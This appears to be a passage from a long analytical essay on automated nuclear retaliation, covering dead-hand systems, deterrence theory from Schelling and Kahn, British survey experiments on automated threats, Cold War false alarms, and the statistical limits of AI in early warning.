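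An explosion-triggered machine needs AI much less than a warning-triggered one, because light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors together are strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. It also does not have to be fast, because a missile that arrives in six minutes is no worse for it than one that arrives in 30, as long as its sensors and transmitters survive. Shorter attack times are therefore an argument only for a warning-triggered machine.

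A machine that waits for explosions before retaliating can launch only the weapons that survive the attack. Those may be more than enough for a state with submarines at sea. A state whose few missiles are at known bases might have none left, and a machine that launched on warning would protect it better. The state with the strongest reason to automate may therefore want the design that depends most on good sensors, which a small state may lack.

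### How automation could let leaders wait

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a deterrent cannot influence an attacker who does not know about it. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to influence the Soviet leadership. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning feels pressure to use the missiles before losing them. If retaliation will follow a real attack even if the leader waits, the leader can take time to find out whether the attack is real.

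In *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Valery Yarynich, the former officer who recalled the mistaken preliminary command, told Thompson that Perimeter took "unique responsibility" away from senior politicians and the military. Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive* quotes an informant saying it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Both quotations come from the same Wired article, so they are not independent, but the explanation fits Podvig's evidence that Soviet planners expected to absorb the first strike.

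A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a leader believes with probability *q* that a warning is true. Launching at once ensures retaliation, but it starts a needless war if the warning is false. Waiting avoids that mistake, but a real attack then goes unanswered with probability 1 − *r*. If the leader considers a needless war ten times as bad as an unanswered attack, launching at once looks better only when

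*q*(1 − *r*) > 10(1 − *q*)

With *r* at 3%, the leader would launch once 91% sure that the warning was true, accepting about a one in 11 risk of starting a war by mistake. With a machine that raised *r* to 81%, the leader would wait until 98% sure, accepting a risk of only about one in 50.

This benefit depends on the leader trusting the machine and on enough weapons surviving for it to launch. Some leaders would also want to fire early for reasons other than guaranteeing revenge, such as destroying enemy missiles still in their silos, and a machine that could retaliate later would not relieve that pressure.

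This argument also applies only if the machine waits for an attack to land. The 2024 War on the Rocks article says that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike and that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. In automatic mode, however, the proposed American system would respond to incoming weapons, so it would make the same hurried decision in the president's place. Lowther and McGiffin could keep the Soviet advantage by having automatic mode wait for explosions and a loss of contact, but their system would then no longer try to save the silo-based missiles.

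### Whether the United States needs it

O'Brien argues in *Whither Skynet?* that the United States does not have the problem that automated retaliation is supposed to solve, for reasons that go beyond warning times. He thinks Russia built its new weapons to get past American missile defences, because it has long feared that those defences, combined with precise conventional weapons, would give Washington a first-strike advantage. Vladimir Putin openly presented the weapons as a way past those defences. Even if a glide vehicle's target were unpredictable, the president would probably know how many weapons were coming, and so how large the attack was. The United States would also still have missile submarines at sea, whatever happened on land.

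O'Brien also suggests simpler ways to keep command working, including mobile posts, redundant links and letters of last resort on American submarines. Restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft would give a president extra hours in the air to assess the situation. All of these measures raise *s* in the formula without giving a machine the power to launch.

O'Brien also objects that a machine would be least reliable when the country needed it most. A Go-playing program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, but in a crisis an adversary would feed false data to American sensors, and a conventional war might destroy the satellites and links that supplied the machine. Designers could make the system tolerant enough to ignore such losses, but O'Brien asks how it would then solve the time problem any better than people do. He would instead use AI to help analysts connect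 evidence. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

Lowther replied that his critics were taking the strength of the command system for granted. He still doubts that it would survive cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, and he cites a study in which David Deptula, William LaPlante and Robert Haddick found that the system had been neglected. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that *s* is 90%. But by his own account, the three also recommend large-scale modernisation, which would raise *s* too. Lowther suspects that even a modernised system would leave too little time, but he doesn't estimate how likely it would be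 to fail. He answers the charge that AI makes mistakes by saying that people do too, and that nuclear safety has always come from layers of protection.

The 2024 article adds that the arsenals of Russia, China and North Korea together exceed the American one. Extra warheads would let an attacker hit more silos and bunkers, but would not help it find submarines.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told Field that a country with a secure second strike can absorb some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is a strong reason to want deterrence to succeed, but a faster launch would not stop missiles already on their way. Automation would save the lives lost in a first strike only if it prevented the attack, and where *s* is already high, it would add little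 deterrence.

In ChinaTalk's discussion, McGuire reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. He thinks removing the human decision there would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, and he expects American crews to obey a valid order. He says Russia automated because it trusted its own people less, and thinks an automated system might therefore be preferable for Russia. McGuire is a former American official judging a rival's military, and Podvig's account gives Moscow another motive, the fear that its leaders would have no time to decide.

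Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, doubts that any government will want such a machine. He argues that militaries need AI to find moving targets and strike them repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also thinks that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so.

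Singer's argument is stronger against a machine that chooses the response than against one that carries out an order given in advance. A ruler who wants to control everything may welcome an order that would still be carried out after his death, as North Korea's 2022 law suggests.

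## Whether a rival would believe an automated nuclear threat

An order to retaliate that remains in force after the leader's death deters only if a rival expects it to be carried out, and rivals have long had a reason to doubt this. Suppose a first strike kills a country's leaders and destroys many of its missiles but leaves most of its cities standing. Retaliation would not undo the attack, and the attacker could respond by destroying the cities, so the surviving officials would have a strong reason to hold fire. An attacker who expects them to do so may doubt the threat even if plenty of weapons and radios survive.

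In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call a threat credible if the target believes the punishment might follow, and effective if the target backs down. Some scholars doubt that nuclear threats are credible or effective, except when a state is defending itself against an attack that could destroy it. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state get its way in other disputes. They argue that rivals don't believe the state would use them. Others, drawing heavily on Schelling, think a state can solve this problem by limiting its own freedom to back out.

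### Giving up the choice

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and hasn't already thrown out their own.

Leaders can bind themselves in milder ways, such as making a public threat that would embarrass them if they backed down, putting their forces on high alert, or giving launch authority to officers who may be less afraid of the consequences. In each case somebody must still choose to launch, and a rival may expect that person to lose their nerve. Even if a launch was suicidal, a computer would not hesitate unless its programmers had told it to take that into account. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expect a threat to be more believable when a machine controls the launch, although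 people would still have to build the machine, switch it on and leave it on.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960, Schelling (1980) uses a simple game to show why a threat can be too certain. A defender wants to stop a rival from taking something. If the rival holds back, the defender gets 1 and the rival gets 0. If the rival takes it and goes unpunished, the defender gets 0 and the rival gets 1. Punishment hurts both, leaving the rival with −*X* and the defender with −*Y*. The defender commits in advance to punish with probability *π*. The rival does better by holding back when

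*π* > 1 / (1 + *X*)

With *X* at 20, this gives the same 5% threshold as the retaliation formula. Schelling then allows for a chance *P* that the threat fails whatever its size, perhaps because the rival never understood it or has unusual priorities. The defender can then expect to get

1 − *P* − *PπY*

With invented values of 10% for *P* and 50 for *Y*, a threat of certain punishment is worth −4.1 to the defender, less than the 0 from making no threat. A threat that carries a 5% chance of punishment is worth 0.65.

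A machine that always fires when triggered is the largest threat a state can make. Schelling's reasoning therefore counts against using one to win a dispute over territory, where a nuclear war would be far worse than giving way. It counts less against using one to deter decapitation, because the victim of such an attack has already lost much. If retaliating would increase those losses by only half, *Y* would be 0.5 and even the certain threat would be worth 0.85. *Y* would be higher if most of the victim's cities had survived, because retaliation would put them at risk.

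A leader can also threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker might not believe a threat to crash on purpose, but can see that the car may crash anyway. The driver has to run the same risk until the hitchhiker gives in.

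An automated system carries a risk of this kind whether or not its owner wants it. Schelling compares such threats to a guard dog that sometimes bites people who aren't trespassing. If the chance of an accidental launch is a fixed share *a* of *π*, the threat is worth making only when

*π* < 1 / (*a*(1 + *Y*))

With *Y* at 50 and *a* at 5%, the limit is about 39%, so a machine certain to fire when triggered would do its owner more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the rival will certainly act if there is no threat, which favours the machine. A state unlikely to be attacked would accept the risk of an accident for almost no benefit.

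### Kahn's doomsday machine

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined the most binding commitment possible in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The United States would spend perhaps $10 billion building a device that could kill everyone on Earth, then bury it thousands of feet underground. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, the machine would seem an ideal way to deter a direct attack. Another version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would also deter lesser offences. The United States would issue a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

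Kahn described these machines to reject them. A Hudson Institute paper lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent, which should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The Doomsday Machine was frightening and inexorable, but Kahn's main complaint was that nobody could control it. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Letting leaders decide instead of a computer would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that much power over the world.

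Kahn thought the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine, and that the first rule in each country's code would probably forbid the other from having one. He expected many people to see building such a machine as the most provocative act short of an attack. He thought most leaders would rather come close to surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

Automated retaliation is closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, in which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, and he considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Lowther and McGiffin's system would be even less extreme, since a president could store limited responses in it, but Kahn's objection about control would still apply in automatic mode.

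### Secrecy, proof and bluffing

According to *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, deterrence depends on an adversary who is rational, understands the threat, and believes that the defender is able and willing to carry it out. A secret machine cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which parodied Kahn's idea, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks. Secrecy also weakened Perimeter as a deterrent.

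A state cannot prove that it has an automated retaliation system just by announcing one, and evidence that the system exists may help an enemy defeat it. Schelling noticed this dilemma in other kinds of threat, such as when a state demonstrates a powerful new weapon and may show its enemy how to build a defence. An attacker who knew exactly what would trigger automated retaliation could try to design a strike that avoided the trigger. If the system were set to retaliate after losing contact with the leadership, the attacker might kill the leaders and then imitate their signal.

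Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated nuclear launch system, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness. Even if a state did share the code, a rival would not know whether the deployed system was running it. A public test could show that a missile can launch without a crew, but not that the government would leave the system switched on in a crisis.

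A state could therefore claim to have a machine that it had never built or switched on, and the claim could work even if the rival doubted it. In the earlier example, the state's people would retaliate only 3% of the time and its machine would work 80% of the time. A rival who saw a 10% chance that the machine was real would put the chance of retaliation at about 11%, more than twice the 5% threshold. On these numbers, a bluff could deter an attack with no risk of an accidental launch. But every frightened state would then have a reason to make the same claim, and rivals would learn to discount it.

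Schwartz and Horowitz expect rivals to take a state's claim that it has automated nuclear retaliation more seriously if the state is losing a war or is led by an autocrat known to distrust the military. Recent progress in AI also makes the technology more plausible. A leader who publicly announces such a system would lose credibility if spies or intercepted messages showed that it did not exist. A government might instead stay vague about whether it has one, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan, and hope that doubt alone makes its rival cautious.

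### Who can switch it off

An off-switch makes an automated retaliation system safer but weakens the commitment to retaliate. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, and its operators would catch nine in ten mistakes. An off-switch would reduce the risk to 0.2%. But if a rival expected the leader to use the switch 70% of the time when the system was about to retaliate for a real attack, the chance of the threat being carried out would fall from 80% to 24% in the rival's estimate.

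How much this matters depends on who can use the switch. If only the leaders control it, the switch would rarely stop the retaliation that the machine was built for, because a successful decapitation strike would already have killed them or cut them off. It would still let them cancel a mistaken launch while they were alive. But a leader who uses the machine to hold on to conquered territory is alive and in contact throughout the crisis, so the rival has strong reason to expect a last-minute change of mind. To make the threat binding, that leader would have to give up the switch and lose its protection against accidents.

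### Testing automated threats in Britain

No state is known to have used an automated system for nuclear coercion, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied it with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

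In the human-controlled version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, he announced that AI would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they supported crossing it.

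The first study's automated threat stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study dropped this sentence and the matching one in the human-controlled threat, because a real system might include an override. This made the two threats more alike and the test harder. Members of parliament (MPs) read the second study's wording. Each member of the public saw one threat, but the MPs saw both in random order because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

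| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points higher with automation |
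| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. But 42% to 47% supported crossing the line, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz think many participants felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia or suspected that Russia was bluffing. In the second study, the difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as a finding.

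An explicit threat had a large effect even without automation. In Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 preprint, all participants first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. After this warning, 35% of people in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted. That rose to 56% after an explicit threat, with the human-controlled and automated versions combined. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%.

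In their first study, Schwartz and Horowitz found no significant difference between automated and non-automated threats in how threatening Russia seemed, or in support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They had expected automation to increase all three. Both threats were explicit, which may already have produced strong views. An aggressor might therefore face little extra political backlash for automating a threat it was going to make anyway.

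### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

The nine-percentage-point difference among MPs amounts to about ten people. It comes from dividing their answers into support for crossing the line and everything else. On the original seven-point scale, the average shift was only 0.18 points, although this was also statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down without thinking that nuclear use was more likely. The MPs may have been less sure how likely a machine that nobody can bargain with was to use nuclear weapons, and so decided to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented threat. The surveys tested neither explanation.

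The results for the public also support commitment theory less than they first appear to. A threat gives leverage by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of an accident by more than 13 points if NATO stayed behind it. On average, therefore, automation did not increase the extra danger people saw in crossing the line. Among MPs, the gap between the two risks was about 12 points under human control and 11 under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down, but this makes sense only if backing down gets the machine switched off, because otherwise the target remains in danger after complying.

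In the preprint, credibility accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. The rest may reflect a general dread of the automated system, and that dread could still influence a government in a crisis.

### What the experiments say about decapitation

The experiments tested whether an aggressor can scare others away from defending its victim, which is a different problem from deterring a decapitation strike. Putin was alive in both versions and could launch a weapon himself, so the human-controlled threat was already fairly strong. After a successful decapitation strike, there might be only a frightened deputy left to order retaliation, or nobody at all, so automation could make a much bigger difference. The threat would also have to deter leaders planning a nuclear first strike, who may be more willing to take risks than the average MP or member of the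 public.

Intelligence agencies in the scenario also removed any doubt that the system was real. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare strong versions of both threats, but it means little can be learned from their results about how people would respond to a possible bluff. In War on the Rocks, they nevertheless treat the surveys as evidence that a reasonable chance that the machine is real might be enough to make states consider backing down. The earlier calculation supports that idea, but the experiments do not, because they never varied how certain participants were that the system existed.

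The findings suggest that automation can shift opinion among people with political influence, even in a nuclear-armed country with a treaty obligation to fight. But MPs risk nothing by answering a questionnaire, and a cabinet facing a real invasion could consult its allies and draw on its own intelligence.

### Using a defensive machine for conquest

A state could build a system to retaliate automatically after a decapitation strike and later change what triggers it. Perimeter requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, while in the Estonian scenario the deployment of NATO strike aircraft would be enough. Both systems could use the same missiles and radio links, so a rival might not know which trigger was in force until the state announced it.

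An aggressor could use a defensive device for the kind of conquest that Schwartz and Horowitz warn about. It would switch the device on after taking territory, leaving the defenders to choose between accepting the loss and risking nuclear war. Pakistan tried something similar without a machine in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear coercion cite the war that followed as a case of failed blackmail. An automated threat is meant to succeed where Pakistan's failed, by convincing the defenders that fighting back would trigger a nuclear response.

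Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was an extreme version of this idea. He thought neither superpower would build a doomsday device, mainly because both were broadly satisfied with the status quo and had too much to lose. That reasoning applies less to a government that wants to redraw its borders or is already losing a war. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but they note that Russia has not made a public commitment to human control like those of the United States, China, Britain and France.

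An aggressor would also have to specify exactly which actions would trigger the machine's retaliation. If the rule covered missiles and strike aircraft, NATO could send ground troops or impose a blockade instead. But in the first study, explicit nuclear threats also reduced support for military action that Putin's warning did not explicitly cover, so a government might struggle to win public backing for these alternatives.

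In their preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO rehearse its response in war games, and that states promise to punish anyone they catch building such a system, for example with sanctions. They also suggest that a threatened government could declare publicly that it will not back down. This might discourage an aggressor who has not yet switched on the system. But if the system is already running, the aggressor can't easily back down, and the declaration would make it harder for the defenders to do so too.

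## False alarms and the limits of AI in early warning

How often an automated system would fire by mistake depends largely on how often it would receive false reports of an attack. American and Soviet warning systems produced many such reports during the Cold War. Some of the most familiar stories about these false alarms are partly wrong, and declassified documents now correct several.

### Five false alarms

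On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which had been operating for only five days, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system identified them as a possible missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. However, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), a study for the US Defense Department, reports that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering to prevent a repeat.

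On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output moved onto the live display for unknown reasons. It calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD investigated for four months (NORAD, 1980), but its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

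In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon caught the mistake because they received some data directly from satellites and radars. Within a minute they noticed signs that the attack was not real, and they dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, adds that missile crews went on the highest alert, but Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but a secret memo written within two weeks is still better evidence than later retellings.

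At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, attribute the false alert to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages to test the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers realised that the data were false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts had received different numbers.

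The error came back on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check messages so they no longer included missile counts. SAC's duty officer had previously sent crews to their bombers at any sign of attack, but now usually had to check NORAD's report against the direct sensor data first.

Accounts differ about which of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, Brzezinski first heard of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The 2012 Archive article dates the call to Brzezinski to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 favours June, because it contains only twos and zeros,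 as the chip's errors would, and because a later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 missiles for November. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, so his account may combine two events.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the bunker that received the data, had a hunch that the warning was false, and Physics Today reports that he held to this view as the further launches appeared. Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to armscontrol.ru, the designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite lined up so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. This explanation is a reconstruction, but the Soviet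 Union apparently began using a backup satellite with a different view the following year.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* gives two opinions on what would have happened if he had reported the warning as a real attack. Blair thought that Soviet leaders, with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated, while Podvig notes that at least three levels of command above Petrov's would have assessed the warning first. Chatham House suggests that his report could have led to a preliminary command, though not directly to a launch.

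On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights but resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended after a few minutes, when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his commanders, for the first time. His remark suggests that the warning reached him, but not that he came close to ordering a launch.

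### How common the alarms were

Most warnings ended much sooner than these. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when officers held a conference to evaluate a possible threat to North America, about one every four days. The officers held another 3,703 routine conferences because of natural heat sources, changes to the sensors and other clearly harmless events.

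Only four warnings led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. Two were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Another came in October 1979, when a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The fourth came in March 1980, when sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles, which had been launched in a training exercise. No warning had ever reached the final stage, a missile attack conference that includes the president.

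Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Although the repairs had cost over $16 million by then, GAO found that false alarms had continued.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that low tension in November 1979 also helped, because it made officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

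### Why a good detector can mislead

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it sounds. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *D* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *F* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without an attack. Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

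P(attack | alarm) = *Dp* / (*Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms will be real. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, the detector would on average give about 100 false alarms and detect about one real attack.

Now suppose that leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100. Over 10,000 such days they would expect 99 correct alarms and one false one, so they would be 99% sure that an alarm from the same equipment was real. If the true chance is still one in a million, they will be almost certain of an alarm that is very probably false.

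The American system of 1979 and 1980 raised alarms far more often than this hypothetical detector, leading to four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If the daily chance of attack were one in a million, fewer than one in 7,000 such alarms would be real, so officers had good reason to doubt them at first. An automated system also needs a starting assumption about how likely an attack is. If it launches whenever its detector sounds, it behaves as though the chance of an attack were already high. If it raises its estimate as a crisis gets worse, somebody must decide in advance how much weight to give each sign of danger.

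### When detectors make the same mistake

Requiring two detectors to agree seems to solve the problem of false alarms. In their 2024 War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin propose using differently designed algorithms, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Under their proposal, a person must step in if the algorithms disagree.

If two detectors each err on one day in 10,000 and their errors are independent, they will err together once in 100 million days. But if just 1% of the errors have a cause that affects both detectors, they will err together about once in a million days, or 100 times as often. The table keeps the daily chance of attack at one in a million.

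| Arrangement | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 27 years | 1% |
| Two that must agree, with 1% of errors shared | 2,700 years | 49% |
| Two that must agree, with independent errors | 270,000 years | 99% |

A third detector with the same weakness would hardly improve the middle row, because the shared cause would set it off too. It would also raise the share of attacks the system missed from about 2% to about 3%, if the detectors missed attacks independently.

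In November 1979, three command posts displayed an attack at once. All three screens showed the output of the same computers, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. Officers got independent evidence from direct links to the sensors. In June 1980, a faulty chip sent different numbers to different places, which made the error easier to spot than if everyone had received the same plausible number.

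Algorithms with different designs can share a weakness if they read the same satellite data. Sunlight reflecting off clouds could trigger false alarms in all of them. Radar would not share that weakness, but it detects missiles later than satellites do.

### How rare a mistaken launch would have to be

A government might accept some risk of a mistaken launch if automation prevented enough attacks. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack without automation, *r* the share of that risk that automation removes, and *w* the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake. If a mistaken launch and the retaliation it provoked would cost the owner as much as being attacked, the machine is worth having only when

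*w* < *ra*

Suppose automation halves the yearly risk of attack, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. It then lowers the overall risk only if it causes mistaken launches less than once every 20,000 years on average.

Two fully independent detectors would easily meet this standard, but two that share 1% of their errors would miss it by a factor of about seven. They could share only about one error in 800 and still pass. The daily risk of one in a million in the earlier example is higher than this yearly figure, so it loosens the standard to about one mistaken launch in 5,500 years. The detectors that share 1% of their errors would still fail.

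The owner could choose to switch the machine on only in crises. If it ran for ten days a year and those days carried nearly all the risk of attack, the pair with shared errors would launch by mistake about once in 100,000 years, which is within the limit. This estimate assumes that errors are no more common in a crisis than in peacetime. If jamming, unusual military movements or damaged sensors made them more than five times as common, the machine would fail the test again.

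The standard is much stricter for a country with a secure second strike, because automation adds little to its deterrent. If the machine removed only 1% of the risk of attack, mistaken launches would have to happen less than once in a million years. The calculation also leaves out the people whom a mistaken launch would kill in the other country.

### Why testing cannot prove it

Engineers cannot establish by observation that a machine would launch by mistake less than once in 20,000 years on average, because they would need to watch it run for about 60,000 years without a failure. After *n* years without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Running 1,000 copies for 60 years would not be equivalent, because copies that received the same data would tend to make the same mistakes.

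A computer could quickly simulate 60,000 years of warning data, but the data would include only the failures that somebody had thought of. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that real data on early-warning failures are scarce, so designers would have to construct most examples. The Soviet designers had considered sunlight but missed the arrangement that probably caused the 1983 alarm. In 1980, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

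Testing can also cause false alarms. After November 1979, NORAD banned connecting a test computer to the main system without warning. *Joint Chiefs of Staff's False Events (1980)* reports that on 5 March 1980, during simulations at a radar site not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD called a conference to evaluate it. Each software update also makes earlier tests less informative, because the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't.

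### What AI could improve

The case for AI in early warning is stronger when people still judge the warning. Sensors must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many harmless events. Software could learn to recognise more of these without discarding real missiles. If it cut false alarms by 90%, an alarm on an ordinary day would be right about 9% of the time instead of 1%. That would help officers decide which warnings deserve attention, but an alarm would still be far too unreliable to justify a launch.

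Agahi suggests that AI could also detect faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. A similar check on NORAD's messages might have exposed the faulty chip sooner in June 1980. But NORAD made simpler repairs. It added ordinary programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, and a new display that showed staff what they were sending to other command posts.

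AI would have helped to different degrees in the other cases. In 1960, better filtering was enough to keep the moon from setting off more false alarms. In 1995, software could have matched the rocket to Norway's launch notice if someone had entered the notice into the system. A program trained on Soviet satellite data from before September 1983 would probably have had no examples of clouds reflecting sunlight into the sensors.

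Fusing data from many sensors could give officers a clearer picture, but it could also create a new single point of failure. The alarm of November 1979 ended quickly because SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's display against other data. If one AI system combined all the data and officers stopped looking at the separate feeds, they would lose that check. Participants at a 2026 workshop warned that using AI to combine early-warning data could make an accidental error more likely (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

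### Unfamiliar attacks and deliberate deception

Machine learning finds patterns in examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Test launches do provide data about individual missiles. In 1966 and 1967, according to Wainstein and colleagues, an American system that monitored radio signals for disturbances detected 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests, or about 94%. Such tests can show how well a system detects launches, but not how well it would recognise an attack with hundreds of missiles, decoys and explosions that disrupt the sensors.

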